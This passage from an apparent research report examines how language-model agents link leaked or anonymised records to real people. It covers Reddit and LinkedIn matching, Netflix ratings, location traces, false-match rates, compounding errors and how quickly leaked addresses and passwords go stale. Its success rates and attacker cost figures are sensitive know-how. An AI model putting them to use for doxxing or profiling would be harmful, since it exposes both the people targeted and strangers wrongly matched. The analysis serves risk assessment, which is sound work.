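With the threshold set so that 99% of the returned matches were correct (99% precision), the classical method found 0.1% of the accounts, embedding search 4.4% and reasoning 45.1%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% for reasoning at what appears to be the same setting.) At 90% precision, embedding search found 26.3% and reasoning 54.2%. Reasoning found about ten times as many accounts as embedding search at 99% precision, but only about twice as many at 90%. Much of the gain from reasoning came from recognising when a plausible candidate was the wrong person.

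The 0.1% figure somewhat overstates the language models' advantage, because the classical method was designed for ratings and here worked from yes-or-no attributes that a language model had extracted from the posts. It ranked the correct account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores did little to distinguish correct matches from wrong ones. Better software would probably have beaten it, but any method limited to yes-or-no attributes seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 45 points.

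### Larger pools, thinner records and a year's gap

Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with different numbers of Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, the reasoning method's recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. Embedding search's recall fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. By extending the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, they projected that the reasoning method's recall would be about 45% with a million accounts and 27% with 100 million.

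The measured decline is encouraging for an attacker, but the projections deserve little weight. Rocher and colleagues compared their scaling law with simpler ways of extending a curve, including straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and found that these produced large errors in both directions. In the birth-date example, someone who had measured only groups of 1,000 and 10,000 would have drawn a line from 98% through 83% and expected 67% at 100,000, when the correct figure is 25%. Long writing histories carry far more information than a birth date, so any such drop would come at a larger group size, but the data, which stop at 89,000, don't show where.

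Another experiment used data closer to the thin records in most leaks. The researchers took 9,781 people who had discussed films in two different parts of Reddit and tried to match their two sets of comments using only the films mentioned and each person's opinions of them. At 90% precision, the reasoning method matched 8.5% of people. Using the same model throughout, it matched 3.1% of those with only one film in common between their two sets of comments and 48.1% of those with ten or more, so the difference came from how much the two records shared.

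The last experiment split the comments of each of 5,000 Reddit users into an older set and a newer set, leaving out the year in between. Each method then had to match the older set to the newer one among 10,000 candidates. At 90% precision, the full language model method matched 67.3% of users, embedding search 38.3% and the classical method 0.4%. At 99% precision, the figures were 38.4%, 16.0% and 0.2%.

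The models could still link a person's comments across a one-year gap because they could use details that change slowly, such as a profession, a home city or an unusual hobby. But everyone in the test had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, and the classical method used only the list of forums each person had used. The result is good evidence that old and new text by the same person can still be linked, but weak evidence about linking two old database rows with a few fields each.

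### Ratings with noise

The comparison that comes nearest to ordinary record linkage is by Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They returned to the Netflix data, where there is no free text to read. For each test they drew a pool of 1,000 customers, took between two and eight ratings from one of them and added noise. Half of the ratings moved by a star, and every date could move by up to 21 days. The agent or the classical method then had to find the customer in the pool. This is the share of customers that each one found:

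| Ratings known | Classical, 14-day tolerance | Classical, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With six or more ratings, software designed in 2008 did about as well as either agent. With two ratings, GPT-5 found many more customers than the software, but Claude 4.5 found fewer, and its results varied widely between pools. Ko and colleagues examined the failures and concluded that Claude 4.5 often did not choose between several plausible candidates, while GPT-5 made more use of weak evidence, such as how close two dates were.

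The paper's abstract compares GPT-5's 79.2% with 56.0% for the classical method, but 60.2% is the fairer comparison because the 56.0% result depends on a 14-day tolerance, which rejects about a third of the dates in a test that moves them by up to 21 days. GPT-5 still leads by 19 points, in a situation where older methods struggle.

Two features of the test make the gain harder to interpret. The agents could write and run code, so GPT-5 may have succeeded partly by writing good matching software, which a human programmer could also do. The researchers also reported only how often each method found the right customer, not how often it named the wrong one. An agent that guesses when the evidence is weak will score higher on this measure than one that declines to answer, although some attackers would find the more cautious agent more useful.

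### InferLink's paired tables

Ko and colleagues also built a test called InferLink from invented records. Each case has two tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five kinds of information, two of which are distinctive enough to narrow the search sharply, and each table has four other columns of its own. In some cases the shared information describes personal habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds. In others it describes times and places, such as entries to a restricted area. The remaining cases mix the two.

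The researchers wrote 20 pairs of tables for each kind of clue and used each pair with three different requests, which makes 180 cases. One request was for an ordinary analysis, for instance of whether customers who write reviews spend more. Another asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables. The third gave it a particular person from one table and asked for their record in the other. Averaged over the three kinds of clue, the agents made the correct link this often:

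| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

GPT-5's linking rate rose from 13% to 85% on the same tables when the request changed, so the lower figure measures the model's tendency to link records, not its ability. Claude 4.5 usually linked them without being asked. Unrequested linking matters for companies whose staff use agents on customer data, but it matters less for criminals, who would request the links explicitly.

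InferLink is of little help in comparing agents with matching software. Two tables of ten people each give only 100 possible pairs, and a program that scored each pair on the five shared columns might well have found every match. The paper reports no such baseline. Ko and colleagues say they deliberately kept the cases simple and left harder ones, such as people who closely resemble each other, for later work. Real leaks often include relatives at the same address, but the invented tables had no equivalent.

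The same paper has a less controlled test on real text. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without names. Ko and colleagues selected 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, after removing those in which users had obviously searched for themselves. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated ten of them from public evidence. Nobody knows how many of the 40 people were identifiable, or how many a good investigator would have identified, so the result shows only that an agent can make such links without special software.

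### Building a profile from a name

Much of the research on agents measures how much an agent can find out about a known person. This is the second step in aggregation, after working out whom the records describe.

In the test by Chen and colleagues on 30 computer scientists, the agent did best with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found an average of 96 facts per person, against 15 from the human experts. Of those 96, 93% were correct, which leaves nearly seven false statements about each person. With GPT-4.1 the agent found 101 facts, but only 79% were correct, so about 21 were false. Building a profile with Gemini took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the experts needed, so the advertised time of under ten minutes applies to runs with other models.

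The software around the model mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-4o returned about 70 facts inside the researchers' agent but only about eight with an ordinary web search, and 71% of those eight were correct. A criminal who types a name into a chatbot will get much less than the agent did, unless someone supplies a comparable agent.

In a second study, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked what the agent had found about them. It found an average of 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of these. But they accepted only 70% of the web pages the agent had attributed to them. The facts in a profile can therefore be more accurate than its list of sources, and anyone who assumed that every listed page belonged to the volunteer would have collected some information about other people.

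The human experts in the comparison may have stopped once they had the main facts, and nobody counted how many facts there were to find, so the study measures precision but not recall. The study also compared the agent with commercial chatbots and research agents, but not with a people-search service or any other tool that works without a language model. The result supports the claim that an agent compiles more detail than a person does in about the same time. It does not show that the agent resolves identities better, because a full name and a university are nearly enough to identify an academic.

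In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 250 active Reddit users whose names they did not know. Their system, AutoProfiler, inferred about 86 details per person from an average of 857 posts and comments. In a related test on Twitter, it cost well under a dollar per profile and a run took about 30 seconds, while the researchers estimated that a person would need an hour. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 1,000 details, which looked accurate, but they had no independent record of the users' lives and could only judge whether the posts supported each inference.

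Fewer than 5% of those users had revealed an explicit identifier, so turning a profile into a name required another source. For the ten most identifiable users, the researchers manually searched LinkedIn for people with the same characteristics. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, and a single candidate for one of them. AutoProfiler, using GPT-4, also named 92% of a group of verified Twitter users, but in that test the model could draw on memorized information about famous people. Most people in a leak are not famous, so this figure doesn't apply to them.

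In a check more relevant to messy data, they replaced a tenth of the comments in a set of invented profiles with comments by other people, and the accuracy of the inferred details fell only slightly. A long record can tolerate some errors of this kind because the genuine material outweighs them. A leaked record with six fields has much less genuine material to outweigh a field that belongs to someone else.

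### From locations to names

Thees and colleagues tested the full process of identifying a person from a record without a name. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each volunteer's real home and workplace, adding invented leisure stops as noise. An agent then tried to name each volunteer using only public web pages and registers.

The agent named 19 of the 43 volunteers and was right about 18. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, for a total of about $96, or $5.35 per correct name. The researchers had also searched for the volunteers, with the answers to check against, and judged that the public evidence was enough to name 25 of them. The agent found 72% of those 25. It correctly gave up on 14 of the 16 people whom the researchers considered impossible to identify.

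An agent that gives up when it would otherwise name the wrong person is valuable, because it can work through a long list without adding many errors. But with only 19 names, the sample's 95% precision is compatible with a true figure as low as about 75%. The volunteers also lived in a country with good public registers. Nineteen of the 43 were in a public residential directory, and nearly half lived in single-household buildings, where very few people share an address.

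The agent's 42% can't be compared directly with Krumm's 5% from 2007, because the studies used different data from different countries, and people and employers put more online in the nearly two decades between them. Thees and colleagues acknowledge that they ran neither conventional software nor a human analyst on their own data. A script that looked up each home address in a current directory would have been an easy and revealing comparison, since older tools can match records by a shared address. The agent's distinctive contribution would be the cases where it had to combine the address with an employer's staff page to choose between several residents.

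### Trained matchers and the missing comparison

None of these studies compares an agent with a matcher trained on examples of correct and incorrect links. The classical methods in Lermen and colleagues and Ko and colleagues both derive from the 2008 Netflix method, which researchers have since improved on without language models. *Expanding the attack surface*, for example, describes a profiling attack whose accuracy on location and grocery-shopping records fell only slowly as the dataset grew. An agent's success against the Netflix method therefore doesn't show that it would beat the best available software.

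On tidy tables, there are reasons to expect a trained matcher to perform about as well as an agent. It compares millions of pairs with very little computation, gives the same answer each time and learns from the data how much weight to give each column. An agent's advantage there may be mostly convenience, because it needs no labelled examples and no specialist to set it up. This lowers the skill required without raising the best achievable accuracy, but it still gives real help to someone who could not have built a matcher.

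Developers have also since replaced the models in these tests (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with stronger ones, so the failures, such as Claude 4.5's trouble with two ratings, may no longer occur. Newer models still could not tell whether two records describe the same person when the records share too little information.

### How far the results carry over to breach data

An ordinary database join already links leaked records that share an email address or phone number, so these studies matter mainly for records without a common key.

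Ko and colleagues' Netflix results are the best guide to such records when they have tidy columns. Conventional matching did nearly as well as the agents when the records had plenty in common. The agents may have had an advantage in the narrow range of cases where the evidence was thin but still sufficient, though only one of the two models showed it. Records from two leaks that share a surname, a birth date and an outdated town probably fall in that range. Film ratings were easier to match than such records, however, because the right customer was always among the candidates and the noise followed a simple rule.

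The largest gains were on free text, where the classical method identified almost nobody and language models identified up to two-thirds of the people. In some respects, the emails, CVs and scanned letters in a breach should be easier to link than forum posts, because they often contain full names, addresses and dates, which Lermen and colleagues deliberately removed from their data. The remaining problem is to decide which of several people with the same name a document describes, which none of these experiments measured directly.

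In other respects leaked documents are harder to link. The Reddit users in the year-gap test had each written hundreds of comments, whereas a breach may contain only one letter about a person, written by somebody else. The film experiment suggests that performance falls quickly when there is so little to compare. The people in several of these studies were also academics or technology workers with a lot of public information online, which an agent with web access could use to check its guesses. It could not do this for someone who appears in an old hospital file and has no public profile.

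Agents are most likely to improve on matching software in cases like the Dana Marrow example, where an old email explains why two records give different towns. None of these studies tested such a case. How often leaks contain such a document is unknown, because published counts cover rows and files, not the information two breaches contain about the same person.

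## False matches and how they spread through a profile

Every query has a correct match in most tests of matching, including the Netflix test by Ko and colleagues and most of the experiments by Lermen and colleagues. But when someone searches a real leak, many of the people they search for are not in the data, and any match returned for those people is false. A method that did well in a test can therefore be wrong most of the time in use.

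### When few people have a match

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this effect. Let π be the matchable share, T the share of matchable people whom the method matches correctly, F the share of matchable people whom it matches to someone else, and G the share of people without a match for whom it returns one anyway. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G).

A hypothetical matcher with T = 0.60, F = 0.05 and G = 0.02 has a precision of 92% if everyone searched for is in the data, 72% if one person in ten is, and 23% if one in a hundred is. In the last case, a search for 10,000 people covers 100 who are in the data and 9,900 who are not. The matcher returns the right match for 60 of the 100 and a wrong one for 5, but it also returns wrong matches for 198 of the 9,900. Wrong matches therefore outnumber right ones by more than three to one, even though the matcher's error rates are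 the same in all three cases.

A matcher can compensate by answering only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues tested this on the Reddit users whose comments they had split by date, adding 5,000 users with no counterpart among the candidates. With a strict enough threshold, their method identified about 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision, even when only one query in 10,000 had a match. They concluded that an attacker could still find some of the identifiable people in a group where few are identifiable.

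The 9% figure is uncertain because a sample of 5,000 is too small to measure the false-answer rate it depends on. When matches are that rare, 90% precision requires returning an answer for at most about one unmatched person in a million. A single false answer among the 5,000 would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%, so the figure must come from a threshold that produced none. But zero false answers in 5,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6 in 10,000, at which precision would be below 2%.

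The estimates vary a lot when matches are rare, as the authors acknowledge. They also used a simpler version of their attack here, because repeating the strongest version often enough would have cost too much. The result is much firmer if one person in ten has a match, since 6 errors in 10,000 would alone reduce precision only to about 94%.

### False links among real voters

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) measured these rates on real people. The task was to take North Carolina voters who had changed address and find them, using only their names and birth years, in a file of one million voters from two years later. Dasanaike removed the correct record from the file for one in five of the voters being searched for. The first three columns of figures come from that test, and the last two are calculated from its results using the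 formula.

| Method | Correct links, voters with a record | False links, voters without one | Precision, 80% matchable | Precision, 10% matchable | Precision, 1% matchable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fuzzylink | 94.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 91% | 49% |
| fastLink | 92.2% | 1.8% | 99.2% | 85% | 34% |
| EnsembleLink | 94.4% | 6.5% | 97.9% | 62% | 13% |
| Splink | 93.4% | 8.8% | 97.3% | 54% | 10% |

The fuzzylink method uses GPT-5.2 to label pairs of records and trains a matcher on the labels. EnsembleLink combines smaller language models with measures of spelling similarity, while fastLink and Splink use Fellegi-Sunter scores.

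All four methods look almost equally good when 80% of the voters have a record. But Splink linked voters who had no record about nine times as often as fuzzylink did, and that difference matters much more when matches are rare. The two methods based on language models came first and third, so using a language model did not by itself prevent false links. The rates are rough, because only about 400 voters lacked a record and fuzzylink's 1.0% represents four of them. Anyone who expected few matches would also raise the threshold, losing some correct links but getting better precision than the table shows.

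G also depends heavily on the data. In another of Dasanaike's tests, which linked names in Arabic, Chinese and four other languages to their English forms, EnsembleLink returned a match for 34% of the names that had no correct match, and fuzzylink for 29%. These results give some reason to doubt Lermen and colleagues' expectation that their rate of false answers would carry over to ordinary internet profiles. They had argued that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about such profiles. Rates measured on tidy English-language records probably don't apply to a collection of leaks from many countries.

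### Errors that small samples hide

False links make up a larger share of all links as a dataset grows, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of records, while the number of true matches rises only in proportion to the number of records. Suppose everyone has two records, and a matcher finds every true pair but also links one in 10 million pairs of records from different people. With 1,000 people, it will probably make no false links. With a million people, it makes about 200,000, for a precision of 83%. With 10 million people, it makes about 20 million, and only a third of its links are correct.

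*Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small test can make a matcher look much more precise than it is. The matcher's precision on the full data was 52%. When it was estimated in the usual way, from a sample of people whose records were already sorted correctly, the estimates were usually close to 100% and always above 80%. If a sample includes only one of several people named Dana Marrow, the matcher can't mix up her records with those of the others.

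*How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) points out that this bias can even reverse the ranking of two methods. A method that links records too freely gets full credit for the extra true matches it finds and hardly any penalty for the false ones. The pools of 1,000 customers and tables of ten people used in tests of agents are small enough for this bias to matter.

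### Whether an agent's confidence is a good filter

A language model can output a confidence level with each match, which makes it easy for an attacker to discard weak ones. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 fictional interviews from the public details of real people who had identified themselves on a Reddit forum, and asked agents to name the person behind each interview. In the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% of all names given were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those given with high confidence.

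However, every interview was based on someone with public web pages, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would confidently name the wrong person when the right one had no such pages.

Wen and Li also tested the models with web search switched off, which removed much of the evidence. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash marked far fewer answers as high confidence, and more than 93% of those were still correct. DeepSeek-V4 Flash marked more, 60% instead of 15%, and the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%. A confidence threshold that works for one model can therefore fail badly for another, or for the same model when it has less evidence.

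### From one wrong link to a wrong profile

A profile usually needs several links, and all of them have to be correct for it to describe one person. If six independent links each have a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all six are correct is 0.95^6, or about 74%. That figure rises to about 94% if each link has a 99% chance of being correct, and falls to about 53% if each has a 90% chance.

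The damage also depends on how the agent links the records. If it compares all six with the same starting record, each error adds one stranger's record, and the average profile contains 0.3 such records. If it matches each record to the previous one instead, the records added after the first error are likely to belong to the stranger too, and the average rises to nearly one.

Suppose an agent links Dana Marrow's shop record to a clinic record that belongs to a different Dana Marrow. The clinic record includes a phone number that also appears in a delivery company's leak and in a landlord's file. The later links are almost certainly correct, because the clinic, the delivery company and the landlord all dealt with the same woman. But the agent was looking for the other Dana Marrow, whose profile now gives this woman's address.

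Errors are not really independent, because all six links are more likely to be wrong when the name is common than when it is rare. Mistakes therefore tend to collect in the same profiles. More than 74% of profiles may then be entirely correct, while the rest contain several errors each.

A second model won't necessarily catch a false match. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers, two Claude models separately judged whether pairs of similar names referred to the same author. Both were highly confident about seven pairs, and both were wrong about one, which consisted of two researchers with the same surname, different Korean given names and several co-authors in common.

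A profile that contradicts itself may be the result of a bad merge. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues had an agent build profiles of ten consenting people from public pages, starting with only their names. About 81% of its claims were correct, and 18% of the fields held values that could not all be true. Without a step that merged duplicates and settled conflicts, accuracy was 67% and 42% of the fields held contradictions. A human researcher reached 95% accuracy with no contradictions but took 4.2 hours, compared with 1.5 for the agent.

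Resolving a conflict between records can also hide a false merge. If most of the records in a profile belong to someone else, keeping the best-supported value will remove the few correct facts. Agents also sometimes explain contradictions away. When Wen and Li replaced true details in the interviews with false ones, several models treated the inconsistencies as transcription errors and kept the candidate that the other details supported. That worked in a test where the false details were planted, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to keep a wrong candidate.

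### Growing profiles accept weaker evidence

Han and colleagues tested whether the size of a profile affects how a model judges the next record. They used suppliers in French public contracts, whose company registration numbers show which records belong together. For each of 266 legal entities, they showed a model a profile of one to sixteen verified records and asked whether a further record belonged to the same entity. Each record gave a name, a city and a postcode. The further record came either from the same entity or from a different one with a similar name, and it stayed the same as the profile grew.

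Larger profiles led to many more false matches. Increasing a profile from one verified record to sixteen raised the false match rate by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models, by 24.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22.0 points in Claude Haiku 5.5. In the open model Qwen2.5-32B, the rate rose from 4.5% to 36.8%. Three of the open models also accepted strangers' records that they would have rejected if they had compared them with each of the sixteen records separately.

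The length of the prompt was not the cause. Repeating one record sixteen times lowered the false match rate in five of the six open models, and reversing the order of the records made almost no difference. Han and colleagues suggest that each new record adds details that a stranger may share, such as a city or a word in the company's name, while the details that set the stranger apart stay the same.

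Larger profiles made the models slightly better at telling companies apart, but mainly they raised all the scores, so that more genuine and false records passed the fixed threshold of 0.5. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 87.6% of the genuine records, up from 18.4%. To separate skill from a general tendency to accept records, the researchers measured the probability that a model gives a genuine record a higher score than a stranger's (the area under the ROC curve). This rose by 0.05 to 0.08 across the open models. When the researchers raised the threshold until false matches were as rare as with one record, most of the extra recall disappeared. Only Qwen3-32B kept a clear gain, from 42.5% to 51.6%.

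One wrong merge also made further wrong merges more likely. The researchers replaced one of four verified records with a stranger's and then offered the model another record from the stranger's company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it 55.1% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the profile contained no wrong record. The rate rose in all six open models and in both Claude models, though for Sonnet 5 the increase was statistically clear only when the model reasoned before answering. Accepting the second record is not unreasonable, since it matches something in the profile. A better matcher would make fewer initial mistakes, but those mistakes might still lead to others.

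False matches did not increase with profile size in Czech and Bulgarian contract notices, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. Adding street addresses to the French records did not remove the increase, so the number of fields is not the whole explanation. The increase did disappear when a model had to sort a whole set of records into groups, but this format led to the opposite error of leaving out records that belonged. A false merge still made further ones more likely in the Czech and Bulgarian data, where replacing one of a profile's four records with a stranger's raised Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of that stranger's next record from 2.4% to 67.5%.

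A single calibrated threshold was enough to correct the drift. In a simulation, 2,572 easily confused records arrived one at a time, and the researchers used records with known answers to choose a threshold that kept precision at the required level. With this threshold, showing the whole profile gave five of the six models 1.3 to 2.1 times the recall of showing only its first record, with no detectable loss of precision. Neither separate thresholds for each profile size nor rechecking the groups later improved the results. Telling the model to look for signs of a different company was unreliable and increased false matches in two models. An attacker could also calibrate a threshold, but would need reliable answers to do so, and leaked data doesn't include a company register that could supply them.

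These records describe companies rather than people, and only companies with at least 17 records each. A company may have dozens of branches, so an unfamiliar address is only weak evidence against a match. A person has one birth date, so a different one is strong evidence that the record belongs to someone else. The drift may therefore be weaker in leaks that include birth dates and stronger in those with little more than names and towns, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

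### Who pays for a false match

Language models can also link too few records. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested them on records from OpenSanctions, a database for checking people and companies against sanctions lists. The models mostly erred by missing matches, either because names were in different alphabets or because the models gave too much weight to a date that was off by one. The database's own scoring system found nearly every true match but also many false ones, because OpenSanctions would rather have analysts reject a false match than miss a real one.

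A fraudster who sends thousands of messages can set a low match threshold without employing any analysts. At the fraudster's break-even precision of about 58%, about 42,000 of every 100,000 profiles would describe the wrong person. Reducing that number is worthwhile to the fraudster only if checking the profiles costs less than the failed messages.

A false match may do little harm if it only puts a stranger's details into a message to the intended victim. It does more harm when the contact details belong to the stranger, who may then receive threats about another person's debts or medical history. A stalker with the wrong address may frighten whoever lives there.

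False matches can also cast suspicion on people who were never in the leak. Suppose an employer searches for its 10,000 staff in the leaked customer list of an embarrassing website, using the invented matcher with G = 0.02. If 100 of the staff were really customers, the search would match 263 staff to records, 203 of them wrongly. Of those 203, 198 would have no record in the leak. Denying that they were customers would not help them much, because many real customers would deny it too.

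Direct evidence of these harms is scarce. Wen and Li found that agents usually gave the right name once it had appeared in their search results, but when they didn't, they named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of cases. Wen and Li warn that a defence that sends an attacker to an unrelated person only moves the harm. They also found 43 apparent matches among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, and withheld the details partly because a mistake could implicate someone unconnected to the interviews. They counted wrong names but did not study what happened to the people named.

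Errors reduce an attacker's profits but don't necessarily reduce the harm, because an error that spares the intended victim may expose someone else.

Checking matches would reduce the number of strangers affected, but it seems to work least well for the people most at risk. Dasanaike had a Claude agent use the web to check 100 links between names in different languages. When the agent reached a verdict, it was right more than nine times out of ten. It reached no verdict on about a third of the links, mostly those involving obscure people and places or names shared by several people or places.

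## How much of an old leak is still true

A record can belong to the right person and still be out of date if that person has since moved, changed jobs or chosen a new password. Birth dates, birthplaces and past events, such as an operation or a criminal conviction, never change, and identity numbers rarely do. Names, main email addresses and relatives change occasionally. Home addresses, employers, phone numbers and passwords change often enough that the age of a leak matters a lot.

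A single leak usually mixes all of these. TechRadar's *A 2013 hack of a Russian cybercrime forum*, from November 2026, also mentions leaked data on 48 million users of the Russian bank Sberbank's loyalty programme, including phone numbers, birth dates and some bank card numbers. The theft took place between April 2017 and February 2022. Many of the cards have probably expired and some of the phone numbers probably belong to other people now, but the birth dates are as accurate as when they were stolen.

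### House moves and a simple survival model

Addresses have the best statistics. If a fraction r of people move each year, and everyone is equally likely to move, the share still at their old address after t years is

(1 − r)^t.

Poleg's *Old/New*, a dashboard of long-run trends, reports that 8% of people in the United States moved in 2023. At that rate, 43% of leaked addresses (0.92^10) would still be correct after ten years.

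The 8% comes from the Current Population Survey, which mainly measures employment. In the much larger American Community Survey, 11.8% of people changed homes in 2024, down from 15.4% in 2010, according to GlobeSt.com's *Household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025). The rate is about 11% without people who arrived from abroad, who would not have had a US address to leak. Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) also gives 11%. Real Estate News' *Only about 1 in 10 households moved in 2024, study finds* (2026) reports a Harvard analysis that found 11.2% of households moved in 2024, with little change in early estimates for 2025. At 11% a year, only 31% of addresses would still be correct after ten years.

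The choice of survey therefore changes the answer by 12 percentage points, but assuming that everyone is equally likely to move is a bigger problem. *Mover Rate Remains Stable at About 12 Percent Since 2008* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2015) reports that the yearly rate in the Current Population Survey stayed between 11.5% and 12.5% for several years. At those rates, the formula predicts that 46% to 49% of people would move at least once in five years. The same survey also asked about five-year moves, and *Overall Mover Rate Remains at an All-time Low* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2017) puts the actual share for 2010 to 2015 at 33.7%.

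The formula overestimates how many leaked addresses are out of date because the same people keep moving. A student who changes flats every September counts as a mover in each of five years, but an address leaked at the start goes out of date only once. After a few years, most frequent movers have left their leaked addresses, and most of the people still at theirs are unlikely to move in any given year.

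Comparing renters with homeowners shows how large this effect can be. In 2017, 21.7% of people in rented homes moved within the year, compared with 5.5% of people in owner-occupied homes. The overall rate was 11.0%, which implies that about 34% of people lived in rented homes. The table applies the formula to each group separately and then combines the results.

| Assumption | Addresses correct after 5 years | After 10 years |
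|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves at 8% a year | 66% | 43% |
| Everyone moves at 11% a year | 56% | 31% |
| Renters only, 21.7% a year | 29% | 9% |
| Owners only, 5.5% a year | 75% | 57% |
| Renters and owners combined | 60% | 40% |
| Actual share, 2010 to 2015 | 66% | not available |

Treating renters and owners separately raises the ten-year figure from 31% to 40% without changing the overall rate. This estimate still predicts more movers over five years than the survey found, because the likelihood of moving also varies within each group.

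The five-year figure also gives a rough minimum for ten years. If people who had stayed at an address for five years were no more likely than anyone else to stay another five, 44% (0.663 × 0.663) would still be there after ten. They are more likely to stay, so the true share was probably higher at the moving rates of that period. Americans have also moved less since then, though the exact trend is unclear because the pandemic may have affected the estimates for 2020 to 2022, as the U.S. Census Bureau warns in its *CPS Historical Migration/Geographic Mobility Tables*. A ten-year-old US address may be right about half the time. Deaths and emigration would lower that a little, since the surveys only count people who still live in the country.

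An average like this hides large differences between leaks. Among people aged 25 to 29, 61.2% had moved in the previous five years, so a student lettings agency's customer list would go out of date much faster than a pension fund's. These rates are also all American, while much of the leaked data described so far concerns people in China.

In the earlier example of a fraudulent message, $1 profiles paid for themselves only if at least 58% of them described the right person. If an outdated address made recipients as suspicious as a stranger's details would, a fraudster using five-year-old addresses would make just under 20 cents per person, and one using ten-year-old addresses would lose about 35 cents. An outdated address probably arouses less suspicion than that, because many genuine companies also have their customers' old addresses on file.

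### Employers, phone numbers and passwords

Employer records go out of date faster than address records. In January 2026, American workers had been with their current employer for a median of 4.1 years (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*). 20.6% had been there for a year or less, and the median was 3.0 years for workers aged 25 to 34 and 9.6 years for those aged 55 to 64 (EconoTimes, *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026*, 2026).

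The simple formula fails here in the same way. If 20.6% of workers changed employer each year at random, only 10% would have the same one after ten years. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 percent of workers age 25 and over...*, 30% of workers in that age group had been with their employer for at least ten years in January 2026. Age explains part of the difference, because the 20.6% includes teenagers. In 2024, 70% of workers aged 16 to 19 had been in their jobs for a year or less, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024* (2024). Most of the rest is probably because some people change jobs often and others rarely do, a pattern that also appears in the housing figures.

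The 30% describes people who have jobs today. Some people in a ten-year-old leak have since retired, become self-employed or died, so the share whose leaked employer is still correct is likely to be slightly lower. If jobs and homes changed independently, both the address and the employer would be correct for about 13% of people after ten years (44% of 30%). The real figure is probably higher, because people who stay in one job have less reason to move.

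A leaked phone number may now belong to someone else, because carriers give abandoned numbers to new customers. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States* (Lee and Narayanan, 2021) examined 259 numbers that two large carriers were offering to new subscribers. Of these, 171 were still tied to accounts at popular websites, and 100 were linked to leaked login details. Anyone who took over one of those numbers might receive the security codes that protected the previous owner's accounts.

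An attacker can't reach Dana Marrow by phone on a number she gave up years ago. But her accounts may be less safe than if she had kept it, and the number's new owner may get calls or threats meant for her. Lee and Narayanan started with numbers that people had already given up, so their figures do not measure how many people keep the same number for ten years.

The most useful evidence on passwords comes from a single university. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues searched for their university's usernames in breaches of hundreds of websites and in a dozen large compilations (*A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks Exploiting Reused Passwords*, 2023). They recovered passwords from the leaked data, tried small variations on them and checked the results against university accounts. Where a breach contained the person's university email address, they guessed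 the password 32.0% of the time. Many accounts stayed vulnerable for years after the leak.

The 32% covers two decades of accounts, so it is not the share of old passwords that would open an account today. It also includes guesses made by slightly altering a leaked password. Passwords that appeared in a breach exactly as the person used them at the university were nearly four times as likely as the altered ones to show signs of misuse, which suggests that attackers mostly try leaked passwords unchanged. A university can also force everyone to change passwords, which many websites never do.

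Email addresses seem to last longer, though the evidence is indirect. In August 2026 someone posted records containing 4.6 million unique email addresses, apparently from the chess site Chess.com. According to *Chess.com (2026) Data Breach*, from Troy Hunt's notification service Have I Been Pwned, 99% of those addresses had already appeared in earlier breaches. So at least 4.5 million previously leaked addresses were still attached to accounts on the site, though some accounts may have been dormant for years.

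The 99% overlap doesn't show how many old addresses still work. Have I Been Pwned took it as a sign of scraping, which is automated collection through a site's own pages or features. If the scraper started with a list of leaked addresses and looked up each one on the scraped site, nearly all the results would overlap with old leaks, no matter how many addresses on the list no longer worked.

### The return of the YouHack data

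In May 2013 someone breached YouHack, a Russian-language hacking forum. Have I Been Pwned's *YouHack Data Breach* records that the breach exposed the email addresses, usernames, IP addresses and hashed passwords of 107,000 members. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that a website stores instead of the password itself. The forum used an old hashing method, MD5, and mostly left out the salt, a random value that makes each hash unique. Attackers can usually recover passwords from such hashes quickly.

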